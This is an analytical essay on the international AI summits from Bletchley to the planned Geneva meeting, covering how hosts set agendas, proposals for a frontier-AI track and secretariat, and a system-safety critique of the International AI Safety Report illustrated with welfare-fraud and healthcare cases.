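# International AI summits and the export of AI safety standards

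## What the AI summits are and how a summit sets an agenda

The AI summits are a series of intergovernmental meetings on artificial intelligence. The British government held the first at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, and South Korea, France and India have each hosted one since. Switzerland will host the next in Geneva in June 2027, and the United Arab Emirates will follow in 2028. Heads of government, ministers, company executives and researchers attend, and every summit so far has produced at least one joint text for governments to endorse.

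The summits cannot regulate anybody. Much of the argument about them concerns their indirect influence over which dangers of AI a ministry hears about first, in a country without a large AI company, and whose tests it borrows to look for them.

| Summit | Date | Host | Official name | Endorsed the final text | One main product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | AI Safety Summit | 28 countries and the EU | An international scientific report on AI risks |
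| Seoul | 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea, with the UK | AI Seoul Summit | 10 countries and the EU (leaders); 27 countries and the EU (ministers) | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises by AI companies |
| Paris | 10–11 February 2025 | France, with India as co-chair | AI Action Summit | 58 countries, plus the EU and African Union commissions | Current AI, a foundation for open datasets and tools |
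| New Delhi | 16–21 February 2026 | India | AI Impact Summit | 89 countries and the EU | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, on access to AI resources |
| Geneva | 21–22 June 2027 (planned) | Switzerland, with the UAE as co-chair | Geneva AI Summit 2027 | – | – |
| UAE | 2028 (planned) | United Arab Emirates | AI Summit | – | – |

The signature counts need some care. New Zealand joined *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) almost a year late and is not among the 28. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, shows that Seoul had two texts, one for leaders and one for ministers. Reported totals for New Delhi range from 88 to 91. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), from the Embassy of India, Belgrade, lists 87 countries, the EU and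 a UN agricultural fund. Costa Rica and Guatemala then signed, bringing the total to the 91 countries and organisations that the Indian news agency IANS reported in *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). China signed at Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi but signed neither of the Seoul texts. The United States and Britain signed at every summit except Paris.

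### How the series runs

The AI summit series has no founding treaty and no permanent office to run it. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a policy memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, points out that this is unusual. States normally create an organisation first, and its secretariat then calls the meetings, as with the annual climate conferences, which grew out of the UN climate convention. With AI the meetings came first, and an organisation may or may not follow. The memo is well informed about procedure, since people who had organised the earlier summits took part in the workshop behind it. Its conclusion that those summits succeeded calls for more caution, because two of its thirty authors work at Google DeepMind and another, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, leads the scientific report that came out of Bletchley.

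In practice the host decides nearly everything, including the theme, the guest list and what the summit should produce. Hosts have mostly followed their own national priorities in these decisions. The memo proposed a small standing team and a shared plan covering several years. Its follow-up, *The Future of the AI Summit Series: One Year Later* (Velasco, Schuler et al., July 2026), found that the structures were still informal, hosts still set the agendas and the secretariat was still ad hoc.

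A country becomes host by offering to hold the summit. In January 2026 the Swiss Federal Council confirmed that it planned to hold a summit in Geneva and had secured the funding, but it left the final decision to the meeting in New Delhi (*AI Summit 2027*, 2026). There, at a session of heads of state and ministers, the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, announced that his country was "ready to host the next summit" and that the United Arab Emirates would host the one after (Swissinfo, 2026).

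The host also pays for and staffs the summit. Switzerland expects to spend close to six million francs, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). It will accept sponsors, provided they have no influence over the strategy, the official agenda or the political results. The government appointed Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the particle physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, to carry out its aims, and her duties include helping to define the summit's themes.

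The summits' limited continuity comes from consecutive hosts sharing the work. Britain co-hosted the Seoul summit six months after Bletchley. India co-chaired Paris a year before hosting its own summit, and the UAE will co-chair Geneva a year before it hosts in 2028, as Sharjah 24 reported in *UAE to host 2028 Artificial Intelligence Summit* (2026). Velasco and colleagues propose making this a rule, with the previous, current and next hosts forming a "troika" like the one in the G20, the group of large economies.

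Nothing that governments sign at a summit binds them. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times in the New Delhi text, attached to charters, platforms, guidance notes and playbooks, most of which the signatories merely "take note of". At Bletchley, governments resolved to build policies on AI risk but allowed that their approaches might differ with national circumstances and law. One argument for non-binding agreements is that a prime minister will more readily attend, and put personal effort into, a meeting that he or she can shape and that creates no legal duties. The drawback is that nobody has the standing job of checking whether governments keep their promises.

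### Five means of setting an agenda

Agenda-setting is influence over which problems governments discuss and how they define them, as distinct from what they decide to do about them. A summit can have this influence without any legal powers. Suppose its programme has a session on AI-designed pathogens but none on the software that screens welfare claims. Even if the participants decide nothing about either, officials in thirty capitals must write a briefing on pathogens, find an expert and work out a national position, and none of them has to do so for welfare software.

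Setting a summit's agenda begins with naming the problem. Early in the Bletchley Declaration, the signatories listed many concerns, including fairness, privacy, bias and deceptive content, and affirmed that all of them were critically important. But the declaration's "agenda for addressing frontier AI risk" covers a much smaller class of systems. It defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", along with some narrower systems whose capabilities could cause harm. Velasco and colleagues use "advanced AI" for nearly the same thing. Because the definition refers to "today's" models, the threshold rises whenever a stronger model appears. A model that was at the frontier in November 2023 no longer is, even if a hospital still relies on it, and any harm it does there falls outside the frontier AI agenda.

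Later hosts chose other names for the summit, and a host can also change its focus. In February 2026 Swiss President Parmelin told reporters that Geneva would concentrate on AI and international law and on building commonly accepted global rules, according to BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*. By August the official theme was "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Office of Communications, in *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), lists two priorities: AI as a driver of prosperity and progress, and its trustworthy, responsible and safe use. International law may well come back under the second. Still, the summit's stated focus changed considerably in six months, and the series has no rule that required Switzerland to consult anyone.

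The host also shapes the agenda by choosing whom to invite, since people mostly raise the problems they have. Britain's guest list for Bletchley included three African countries (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda) and two Latin American ones (Brazil and Chile). These governments attended the first day, when ministers met. On the second day, a smaller group of leaders agreed a further statement, on the safety testing of AI models. Their discussion was the closest the summit came to a practical standard. Seoul kept this two-tier format, and the ten countries behind its leaders' declaration were the G7 members plus South Korea, Singapore and Australia. Paris had more than a thousand participants from over a hundred countries, and a meeting that large raises more problems but has less time for each.

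Drafting is less visible. Whoever writes the first draft of a declaration chooses the headings under which everyone else will comment. A revised draft of the New Delhi text, circulated by the secretariat of the Council of the EU as *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), already has a preamble, with "(number)" in place of the count of participating countries. The revision suggests that governments do get changes made. Bargaining can also run late. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026), published by Fortune, notes that the declaration came out on a Saturday night, a day after most people expected it. Large delegations with staff to spare are best placed to take part in this process. A country that signs in the following week, as Costa Rica and Guatemala did, can only accept or reject the text. Refusing to sign can also be useful, though mainly for governments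 whose absence people will notice, such as Britain and the United States, which made news by not signing in Paris.

A summit can also commission a report, which depends less on the next host than the other four means do. After Bletchley, British ministers told the UK Parliament that Bengio would lead a "State of the Science" report to build a shared understanding of what frontier AI can do and what risks it poses. This became the *International AI Safety Report*, whose first full edition appeared in January 2025, less than two weeks before the Paris summit. A second appeared shortly before New Delhi. By then the French and Indian hosts had turned to jobs, energy, investment and access, but their guests still had a long scientific report on the risks of general-purpose AI, with a scope that dated back to the British summit.

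The last of the five is a date. Because another summit is always coming, participants can promise to have something ready for it, and others will notice if they arrive with nothing. The official programme for *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) asked some participants to report on how they were fulfilling their Bletchley commitments. In Seoul, AI companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks in time for Paris. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, gives the deadline as 10 February 2025, the day the Paris summit opened. Velasco and colleagues consider this regular schedule essential to turning early talks into firm commitments. That is plausible, but a company may meet a deadline with something it would have published anyway, and the only penalty for missing one is embarrassment.

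### From agendas to standards

Setting the agenda matters more if the problem comes with a ready-made way to measure it. Most of the measuring is done by AI safety institutes, state-backed bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. Britain launched the first around the time of the Bletchley summit so that government could do its own testing. At the Seoul summit, governments agreed to link these institutes in an international network, as Computer Weekly reported in *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). By January 2025 the network included institutes or their equivalents from nine countries, along with the EU's AI Office. Kenya was the only African member, there were no Latin American members, and China was not a member. The network and some of the institutes have since changed their names, and Britain's AI Safety Institute is now the AI Security Institute.

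The tests and templates that come out of this work are often called standards, which causes confusion because the word has three senses. Lawyers usually mean a rule that a regulator or court can enforce. Engineers are more likely to mean a specification agreed on by expert committees at a standards body such as the International Organization for Standardization. Firms may follow or ignore such a specification until a law or contract requires it. In AI policy, the word also covers any template or test that people copy because it exists and they need one, such as a safety plan that one company publishes and a rival adapts, or a set of test questions that one institute borrows from another.

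Summits deal almost entirely in informal standards, but these can later take on a role in law. Velasco and colleagues note that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can use to show that they comply with European law, built on commitments from earlier summits. The export of safety standards means that one country adopts standards from another, whether through law, the market, a testing method or diplomacy. An informal test may even spread further than a law because no parliament has to vote on it, but for the same reason the people it affects may never get a chance to object.

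### Five views of the series

Most of the people who argue about the summits hold some version of five views, and some hold more than one.

Some people want the summits to return to focusing on the most capable AI and keep that focus. They argue that other forums already deal with AI in general, and that the gravest risks come from a small number of systems that only a few countries and companies can build.

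Opponents of their definition reply that safety is sociotechnical, meaning that one has to consider a technology together with the people, organisations and institutions that use it and are affected by it. On this view, a summit focused mainly on model risk, the risk from what a model can do, will miss deployment risk, which arises when the model is used in a particular hospital, language or police force.

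A third group objects that a few rich countries write the standards and pass them on to the Global Majority (the countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania, where most people live). Others say that the summit hosts seek investment and prestige, and that companies help write the rules they will later follow.

The remaining view is that the work belongs elsewhere. Some would give it to the United Nations, which has set up a scientific panel of 40 experts and opened its own Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026 (Brookings, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026). Others would prefer a coalition of the states that have powerful AI.

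These disputes rest on a disagreement about what safety is, and evidence can settle only part of it. Three other questions are easier to test. If summits do not change what governments and companies do, it matters much less who controls them, and both enthusiasts and critics have overrated them. If a safety test produces the same result in Nairobi as in London, the complaint about exported standards loses much of its practical force, though the complaint about who had a say remains. If informal meetings tend to fade once their first sponsors leave office, defenders of the present arrangement need a better reason to keep it than its early speed. Governments have faced this last problem before, with nuclear material, aircraft, banks, the climate and the ozone layer, and they did not always choose the same kind of institution.

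## The case for summits devoted to the most capable AI

The fullest case for keeping the summits on frontier AI is the January 2025 memo by Velasco and colleagues. One of its lead authors, Henry de Zoete, advised the British prime minister on AI until July 2024, led Britain's work on the Bletchley summit and helped negotiate Seoul, so he is partly defending his own work. The memo appeared shortly before the Paris summit, when the French plans for a wider agenda were already public. It proposes that the summits keep a protected core on the most capable systems, to which each host can add other subjects.

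### Why a narrow forum

The G7, the G20, the BRICS group of emerging economies, the OECD and the United Nations all discuss AI, but none deals only with the most capable systems. In *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, written for the research organisation GovAI in the same month, Dennis, Clifford and colleagues add that China regards itself as a founding member of only two international forums on AI, the summits and the UN. They consider the UN poorly suited to working out detailed technical agreements between major powers, and note that China does not accept the G7 or the OECD as legitimate places for global governance. That left the summits as the only forum that both focused on the most capable systems and included the necessary governments, among them China.

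This description was fair in January 2025, but it is less accurate now because the summits have moved away from the gap they were supposed to fill. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) describes the New Delhi summit as a shift in organising idea from AI safety to adoption and development. The need for a forum on frontier AI may be as great as ever, but that need alone does not show that these summits should be the forum.

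Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI systems, and a few states have jurisdiction over them. A promise that covers all of those companies deals with much of the danger at its source, whereas a promise from a hundred other governments changes little about how anyone trains or tests a frontier model. Velasco and colleagues therefore worry about the scope of summits. They do not object to the Seoul summit, which added the benefits of advanced AI to its risks, but the Paris summit went further and took in subjects such as culture and the future of work. Once a summit also covers a subject such as misinformation in general, a much larger group of technology companies has to attend, which brings in old disputes about regulating social media. The memo cites the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals, as an agreement that benefited from a narrow scope.

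The authors also expect small groups to agree faster, based on the record of large international bodies. The summits offer some support for this. The leaders who agreed the Bletchley statement on safety testing were a subset of those invited, and Seoul, with about thirty governments, produced the companies' safety commitments. New Delhi's far larger group settled on a text full of voluntary measures. But four summits are very few, and they differed in much more than size. China declined to sign even at the small Seoul summit, and when the United States declined at the large Paris summit, it had just changed presidents.

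Finally, regular dates put pressure on people to deliver. Velasco and colleagues believe that the summits strengthened the safety teams inside AI companies. This could happen because an executive who must present a safety plan to ministers needs staff to write it. Two of them work at Google DeepMind, so they are well placed to have noticed this, though their employer also has an interest in people believing that voluntary summits work. The pressure has probably eased as the summits have moved further apart. Bletchley and Seoul were about six and a half months apart, the next gap was nearly nine months, and the one before New Delhi was twelve. Geneva will come sixteen months after New Delhi, so a company that promises something "by the next summit" now has more than twice as long to do it as it had in 2023.

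### Two tracks and who gets into them

The memo's main proposal is to split each summit into two tracks. Track 1 would handle the governance of advanced AI, including cross-border risks and "regulatory convergence" (making countries' rules more alike). The authors suggest four criteria for entry: a country's own AI capabilities, its jurisdiction over developers of state-of-the-art systems, its concentration of expert talent, and its regulation, whether in place or in development. They think sixteen members could qualify: Australia, Canada, China, the EU, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, the UAE, the United Kingdom and the United States. The leading AI companies would also join, as observers if governments prefer to limit membership to states.

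Track 2 would cover public-interest uses of advanced AI, such as scientific research, and the technology's wider effects on society. It would have no capability test. A country could join if the host invited it or the steering committee, made up of Track 1 members, proposed it. The authors recommend that governments put their political effort into Track 1, including any joint declaration.

The steering committee would set the agenda for Track 1, using a multi-year roadmap that it updates with expert advice, and the host would set the agenda for Track 2. The host would also keep the final say over what its summit produces, so even if the committee put safety testing on the agenda, an uninterested host could let the session end without a result.

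The obvious objection is that most of the world would be outside the track that matters. All sixteen proposed members attended Bletchley, but so did thirteen governments not on the list: Brazil, Chile, Indonesia, Ireland, Israel, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Switzerland, Türkiye and Ukraine. Africa and Latin America would have no members. Velasco and colleagues anticipate the complaint about "a small club of rich countries" deciding for everyone else. They reply that Track 2 lets the others take part, that countries with fewer resources already sit in the global bodies that handle broader AI questions, and that the summits should regularly align schedules and share information with the UN.

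This reply answers the complaint about attendance much better than the complaint about influence. A Nigerian minister in Track 2 could argue for better access to AI in schools. But Track 1 would discuss which tests a powerful model ought to pass, and any convergence of rules would start there, so Nigeria would see both only after they were settled. The UN link has the same limit, because a shared timetable informs the UN's members but doesn't give them a vote. A defender could say that Track 1 would mostly place duties on its own members, so a country without a frontier company loses little by staying out. That seems right for promises about how to train a model, but it is less convincing for tests and thresholds, which other countries may well copy.

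The argument from small numbers also supports less than the memo claims. It is a reason to have roughly sixteen members, whoever they are. Spain and the Netherlands are on the list although neither has a leading frontier developer, so countries can evidently qualify in other ways. Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026), an account of a workshop held with Swiss officials, mentions Brazil and Kenya among the countries whose emerging regulation participants found instructive. Both could plausibly join under the memo's fourth criterion, and a group of eighteen would hardly be slower than one of sixteen.

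Don Wallace, one of the proposal's main co-authors, works on policy for Google DeepMind, and the proposal would give companies like his a place at summits that exclude most governments. The memo carries a notice that its co-authors do not necessarily agree with every recommendation, and they include researchers at Tsinghua University and at institutes in Beijing and Shanghai, so it is hardly a company document. The conflict of interest mainly concerns whether companies should attend. There is a good practical reason to include developers, since they know the technology and would have to carry out whatever the governments agree. Observer status would secure most of that benefit and seems the safer of the memo's two options.

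### Continuity from one host to the next

The rest of the design is meant to stop each host from starting afresh. It borrows the idea of a shared roadmap from the EU's rotating presidency, in which three successive countries write a joint eighteen-month programme and each keeps its own priorities within it. The three hosts in the summit "troika" would plan together in the same way. The paper concedes that the largest of the three could dominate, and that a host tied to a roadmap has less room to react to new developments.

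Only Track 1 members could bid to host, and they would vote on the bids two years ahead. Hosting would rotate between regions where feasible, but the memo's list of Track 1 members includes no country from Africa or Latin America, so neither region would have a candidate when its turn came. Dennis and colleagues propose a better arrangement, in which a leading AI state and another country run each summit together. They suggest that the host should perhaps be a country with frontier companies, but admit that this excludes most of the world.

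The secretariat would consist of a small permanent unit and a team that each host appoints. It would keep records, handle logistics and follow up earlier commitments. Velasco and colleagues advise against a full international secretariat for now. It would take money and long negotiations, and choosing an organisation to house it could damage trust, since China, for instance, does not belong to the OECD. The small secretariat may be the least controversial part of the plan. *Multistakeholder promises and power gaps in global AI summits* also faults the summits for incoherent organisation, although its concern is that civil society and academics have too little say in the agenda.

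Between the annual summits, Track 1 countries would hold a technical meeting. Officials and experts would review progress on past promises, discuss an interim edition of the scientific report and prepare for the next summit. The paper acknowledges that this could deepen the division between insiders and everyone else.

### What Paris was supposed to do

About three weeks before the Paris summit, Dennis and colleagues proposed three tests of its success: whether governments secured the future of the series by agreeing on its scope, timing and method of choosing hosts; whether the United States and China both took part at a senior level; and whether there was visible progress on the companies' safety plans, the scientific report and the institute network, all begun earlier. They thought preserving existing commitments might matter more than adding new ones while a new administration settled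 in. Three of these five authors also worked alongside Dennis on the Velasco memo, either on its main text or in its wider author group, so the two documents are closer to a single opinion than to two independent ones.

Paris did poorly by these standards. India became the next host, but the series still had no settled scope or procedure for choosing hosts. China signed the final statement. The American vice-president, JD Vance, attended but told the audience that he was not there to talk about AI safety. A civil society tracker cited by the ITU found that six companies had fully met their Seoul commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short.

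Dennis and colleagues had expected safety to remain a core part of Paris, within the "trust in AI" track, one of five. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that participating organisations hastily arranged their own sessions on security threats and company safety plans in hotels around the city. He reports that discussion of the *International AI Safety Report* took place in a back room, and that the opening speaker dismissed existential risk, the possibility that AI destroys or permanently disempowers humanity, as science fiction. He writes as a disappointed member of the AI safety community, but he also noticed that the summit had little to say about the harms AI already causes. If he is right, the wider agenda did not simply shift attention from existential risk to existing harms.

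Ó hÉigeartaigh's account supports the memo's case by showing that a safety track is worth little when the host controls it, but he draws a different conclusion. He thinks the summits should not be steered back towards Bletchley's aims, because a meeting that tried to combine extreme risks, economic growth and social harms would confuse all three and produce weak results on each. He wants separate channels for frontier safety, starting with the British and American institutes and then adding allies, with countries such as Singapore serving as intermediaries with China. This would keep the narrow scope and small numbers but lose the summits' political deadlines and, at least at first, China's participation.

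He also expected a narrow focus to make American support easier to get. The New Delhi summit is weak evidence against this. The United States endorsed the summit's broad declaration, which Brookings reads as a sign that it may accept voluntary cooperation while still opposing formal global structures for governing AI. China also signed, and sent a vice-minister of science and technology, according to *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* by IAPS, an American AI policy think tank. The summit therefore produced the best result since Bletchley on GovAI's second test, but with an agenda that supporters of a frontier focus would not have chosen, so they may have to decide whether they want that focus or that result more.

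### What has come of the proposals

In their July 2026 update, Velasco and colleagues credit the summit series with widening participation and naming its hosts through 2028. They again argue for most of the original memo's other recommendations. The memo had called for work on a secretariat to begin within six months and for formal rules on participation to follow within a year, but neither the secretariat nor the rules existed eighteen months later.

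| Proposal of January 2025 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Separate track for frontier AI | Not adopted |
| Hosts chosen by vote among bidders, two years ahead | Hosts known about two years ahead, but countries volunteer |
| Troika with a shared roadmap | Next host co-chairs; each host still sets its own agenda |
| Small continuing secretariat | Not adopted |
| Annual summits with technical meetings between them | Sixteen months between New Delhi and Geneva; the update still calls for technical meetings |

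The memo's procedure had little to do with the early notice. In *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027* (2025), the Swiss Federal Council announced two years in advance that it intended to host, and asked its ministries to start preparing with India.

Switzerland is unlikely to introduce a Track 1 that would exclude Switzerland itself. In New Delhi its president urged smaller nations to "organise" so that the future of technology would not be left to a few big powers, BOOM reported. In July 2026 a Swiss minister, Albert Rösti, addressed the UN's Global Dialogue, which drew people from more than 170 countries. He said Switzerland would press for participation by everyone, including developing countries, as one of its themes in 2027, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026).

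A secretariat has better prospects than a frontier track. Swiss officials told the Global Network Initiative workshop in May 2026 that they wanted continuity in the summits' work and were considering how to give the series a firmer institutional basis without duplicating the UN's Dialogue. The frontier track will probably have to wait for another host. The UAE, which will host the 2028 summit, and Japan, which has expressed interest in hosting a later one, are both on the memo's list of sixteen.

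## The case that safety belongs to whole systems, not to models

A government can take its idea of AI safety from the summits without joining a frontier track, just by reading the *International AI Safety Report*, the scientific review that came out of the Bletchley summit. Some safety engineers think the report wrongly treats safety as a property of the AI model. They argue that many software accidents come from interactions between a program, its users and the organisations around them, which no test of the program alone would reveal.

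### The report that came out of Bletchley

Britain commissioned the review from Bengio on behalf of the governments at Bletchley and supplied its secretariat. The UK government announced the review in *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), which gave it a "narrowly defined scope" covering the latest research on frontier models, and ruled out policy recommendations. In *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio writes that the UN's climate panel inspired the design.

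Governments nominate an advisory panel, whose members have ranged from computer scientists to ministry officials, but the panel only comments on drafts. A separate team of researchers writes the text and has full discretion over it. Civil society groups and companies, including Google DeepMind and Anthropic, also review drafts. According to the UK government's publication page for the first full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), neither industry nor governments influenced the content. The circle of people involved is fairly small, though. Lucia Velasco, who is listed first on the proposal for a frontier track, belonged to the writing group for both full editions, and Claire Dennis of GovAI worked in the secretariat for the first.

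The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), which was ready for the Seoul summit, aimed to identify risks and evaluate "technical methods" for dealing with them. The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), drew on the work of 96 experts, and the second (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) was written with guidance from more than a hundred. Bengio thinks the field moves too fast for a yearly report, so since October 2025 he has also issued shorter updates, beginning with the First Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

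| | January 2025 edition | February 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory panel | Nominees of 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN | The same list without the United States |
| Risks with a section of their own in one edition only | Bias, privacy, copyright, the environment, market concentration, the global gap in AI research | Loss of human autonomy |
| Safety of an AI system | "The property of avoiding harmful outputs", with examples | Being "unlikely to cause harm", through misuse or malfunction |
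| System safety | A passage among lessons from other industries | One of fourteen methods in a table on risk analysis |

Bengio and colleagues explain that they narrowed the second edition to "emerging risks", those at the frontier of AI capabilities, because uncertainty is greatest there and the new UN Panel could look at broader concerns. The second edition therefore has less on bias and privacy than the edition that drew the engineers' criticism.

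### What Dobbe objects to

That criticism came within a week from Roel Dobbe, who trained as a control engineer and teaches at Delft University of Technology. He published his response five days before the Paris summit. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) relies heavily on the work of Nancy Leveson, an American engineer and a pioneer of system safety. This discipline manages hazards across a whole system, including its operators, managers and regulators. Dobbe wrote the paper quickly and calls it incomplete. He also runs a laboratory that develops system safety methods for AI, so he is recommending his own field.

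His main criticism is that AI safety researchers confuse safety with reliability. A component is reliable if it consistently meets its specification. A face recognition system can do grave harm precisely because it is accurate, if officials use it to persecute a minority. Weather forecasts are often wrong, yet flying remains safe because crews receive live measurements and train for sudden changes. High reliability is therefore neither sufficient for safety nor always necessary.

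This seems right, but Dobbe's evidence from the Report is weak. He cites a sentence where the Report acknowledges that no current method can "reliably prevent" even overtly unsafe behaviour. But "reliably" describes how well the safeguards work, not what safety is. The glossary supports him better. If safety means avoiding harmful outputs, one can judge it from outputs alone, and the glossary's definition of a "system" included content filters and user interfaces but not the user.

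If safety depends on a model's surroundings, a developer cannot build it into the model beforehand. Companies usually train a general model and then add corrections, such as further training on human feedback or filters that block some answers. Dobbe accepts that these may make a model more reliable, but he argues that a safety requirement has to start from where the model will be used. On a hospital ward, for instance, engineers would first need to know what must never happen there before working out what the requirement demands of the software, the nurses and the ward's procedures. He sees the same habit in the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice, where separate working groups handled technical and non-technical measures. Bengio, who had a leading part in the summits' report, chaired the group on technical measures.

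Dobbe also dislikes the phrase "unintended harm", which the Report applies to malfunctions that hurt people even though the user meant no harm. He asks whose intentions count. Once a developer knows that its model invents medical facts, it should expect the model to do so again, even if a patient does not. Calling the resulting harm unintended can shift responsibility to the person least able to prevent it.

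Engineers in older fields have largely accepted this point. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a paper on the Chinese word that covers both "safety" and "security", includes "reasonably foreseeable misuse" in its definition of safety. It also cites an international standard, ISO 21448, under which a product can pose an unreasonable risk although nothing in it has failed. In a fatal crash in Florida in 2016, for example, a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a lorry, and the company stressed that drivers must stay attentive. American investigators acknowledged human error but also found that the car's design had let the driver rely too much on the automation, as Dobbe (2022) recounts in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*. In fairness, the Report uses "unintended" mainly to separate malfunctions from deliberate misuse, and sorting risks this way need not settle who is to blame.

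Leveson uses the term "curse of flexibility" for a problem peculiar to software. The strength of steel limits what a bridge builder can make, but a programmer can always add another function, and then a patch when it causes problems, so the limit becomes what people can understand. Dobbe regards generative AI as the extreme case, since even its developers cannot explain most of what goes on inside a large model. Building products on somebody else's model makes this worse, because the people who know the software then have little contact with those who know the clinic or tax office where it is used. Bengio and colleagues describe the related danger that a single fault in a model can spread to all the applications that depend on it.

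Dobbe therefore concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron, because a claim about safety needs a context and a general-purpose model has no particular one. This argument alone shows only that the model's safety is unknown, since nobody can call it safe or unsafe without knowing its use. To reach the stronger conclusion, Dobbe needs his further argument that generality pushes software into complicated settings with hazards of their own. He is more careful in the text than in the heading. Asked whether such systems are fundamentally unsafe, he answers "In some ways, yes", and his practical advice is modest: where lives are at stake, it may be wiser to use a simpler system that engineers can analyse.

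### Hazards, constraints and control

Leveson's method begins with the losses that people want to avoid, such as deaths or ruined livelihoods. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under the worst surrounding conditions. A car that cannot stop within the distance its driver can see is in a hazardous state even on an empty road, because the road will not always be empty. Engineers concentrate on hazards because they can act on them, but they cannot control who steps into the road. They then invert the hazard to get a safety constraint, in this case that the car must always be able to stop within the distance its driver can see.

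Something then has to enforce the constraint. Leveson calls this a controller, and it may be a person, a program or a public body. According to Dobbe, a controller works only if it has a goal that includes the safety constraints, the power to act, a way to observe what is happening, and an adequate picture of the process it controls. Controllers form a hierarchy called the control structure, which runs from the legislature and the regulator down to the operator. Orders pass down the hierarchy and feedback passes up.

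Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) turns this into a procedure. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) describes four steps: analysts identify the losses and hazards, draw the control structure, look for control actions that would be unsafe, and trace how each could occur.

An imaginary agency pays childcare support to 100,000 families, of whom 1,000 have claimed money they are not entitled to. It buys a model to find them. The specification requires at least one in ten of the flagged families to have an irregular claim, ten times the rate among all families. The model flags 5,000 families and 500 of them have irregular claims, so it meets its specification even though the other 4,500 did nothing wrong.

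What happens to those 4,500 depends on the rest of the system. If a caseworker calls to ask for a missing receipt, most of them lose ten minutes. If the agency stops payment as soon as a score passes the threshold and demands back several years of payments, they may lose their homes. The same model, with the same score on any test of the model, could lead to either outcome.

| Controller | What it controls, and how | Feedback it needs |
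|---|---|---|
| Parliament and ministry | The agency, through law, budgets and fraud targets | Court rulings, audits, the number of families wrongly accused |
| Data protection regulator | The agency, through inspections and orders | Complaints, access to the model's inputs |
| Agency managers | Caseworkers and the model, through thresholds and time allowed per case | How many accusations fail on appeal |
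| Caseworker, with the model's score | Payments to families, by continuing, stopping or reclaiming them | The family's documents and explanation |

Leveson distinguishes four ways in which control can go wrong, and this agency could make all four errors. A caseworker could stop a payment without evidence, or nobody could restore it when the missing receipt arrives. The agency could demand repayment before an appeal is heard, or keep a family under suspicion long after the case should have closed. Each error may stem from an arrangement that looks harmless to the people who decided on it, such as a fraud target that leaves four minutes per file, or an appeals office that never tells managers how often it overturns their decisions.

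A suitable constraint would be that no family may lose a payment because of a score alone. The ministry could put this into law, the agency could build payment software that cannot stop a benefit until a caseworker has recorded separate evidence, and managers could give caseworkers enough time to gather it. None of these measures changes the model. A more accurate model would help by flagging fewer innocent families, but those it still flagged would have no more protection than before.

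Dutch authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud. Many fell into debt and had to sell homes or vehicles. The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that a risk classification system had played a part. The same year, a court in The Hague ruled against SyRI, a government instrument for detecting benefit and tax fraud, finding that its legislation did not specify which facts could justify calling someone a higher risk. Dobbe argues that officials should have treated the effect of a false accusation on a family's finances and health as part of the process. But the Dutch algorithms also discriminated by ethnicity and income, so a good test of the model might have caught part of the problem.

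*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes a model used in American healthcare to choose which high-risk patients should get extra care. Its developers used the cost of a patient's past treatment to measure how ill the patient was. Black patients in the United States spend far less on care for the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers had been worried about bias, but predicting costs more accurately would not have removed it.

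### Systems thinking in recent AI research

Kroll and colleagues, one of whom works at Google Research, use the history of industrial disasters to make much the same case as Dobbe. They treat benchmark scores for "safety" or "alignment" as properties of a component. Responsible design needs these properties, they argue, but they cannot establish that the whole system is safe. Boeing's 737 MAX shows the danger of applying such evidence in a new setting. Boeing told regulators that a new subsystem had performed well in a military tanker, but it worked differently in the airliner. Pilots did not learn of the differences, and fatal crashes followed. A ministry that accepts a model because it passed a test abroad is making a similar inference.

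They also reject the "Swiss cheese" picture of safety, in which each layer of defence has holes but the holes rarely line up. Bengio and colleagues use that picture to explain why companies should combine several imperfect safeguards. It works if the layers fail independently. In the welfare agency they would not, because the same fraud target makes caseworkers hurry and gives managers a reason to ignore appeals. This is a good reason not to judge safety by the number of layers, but it gives little reason to stop using several.

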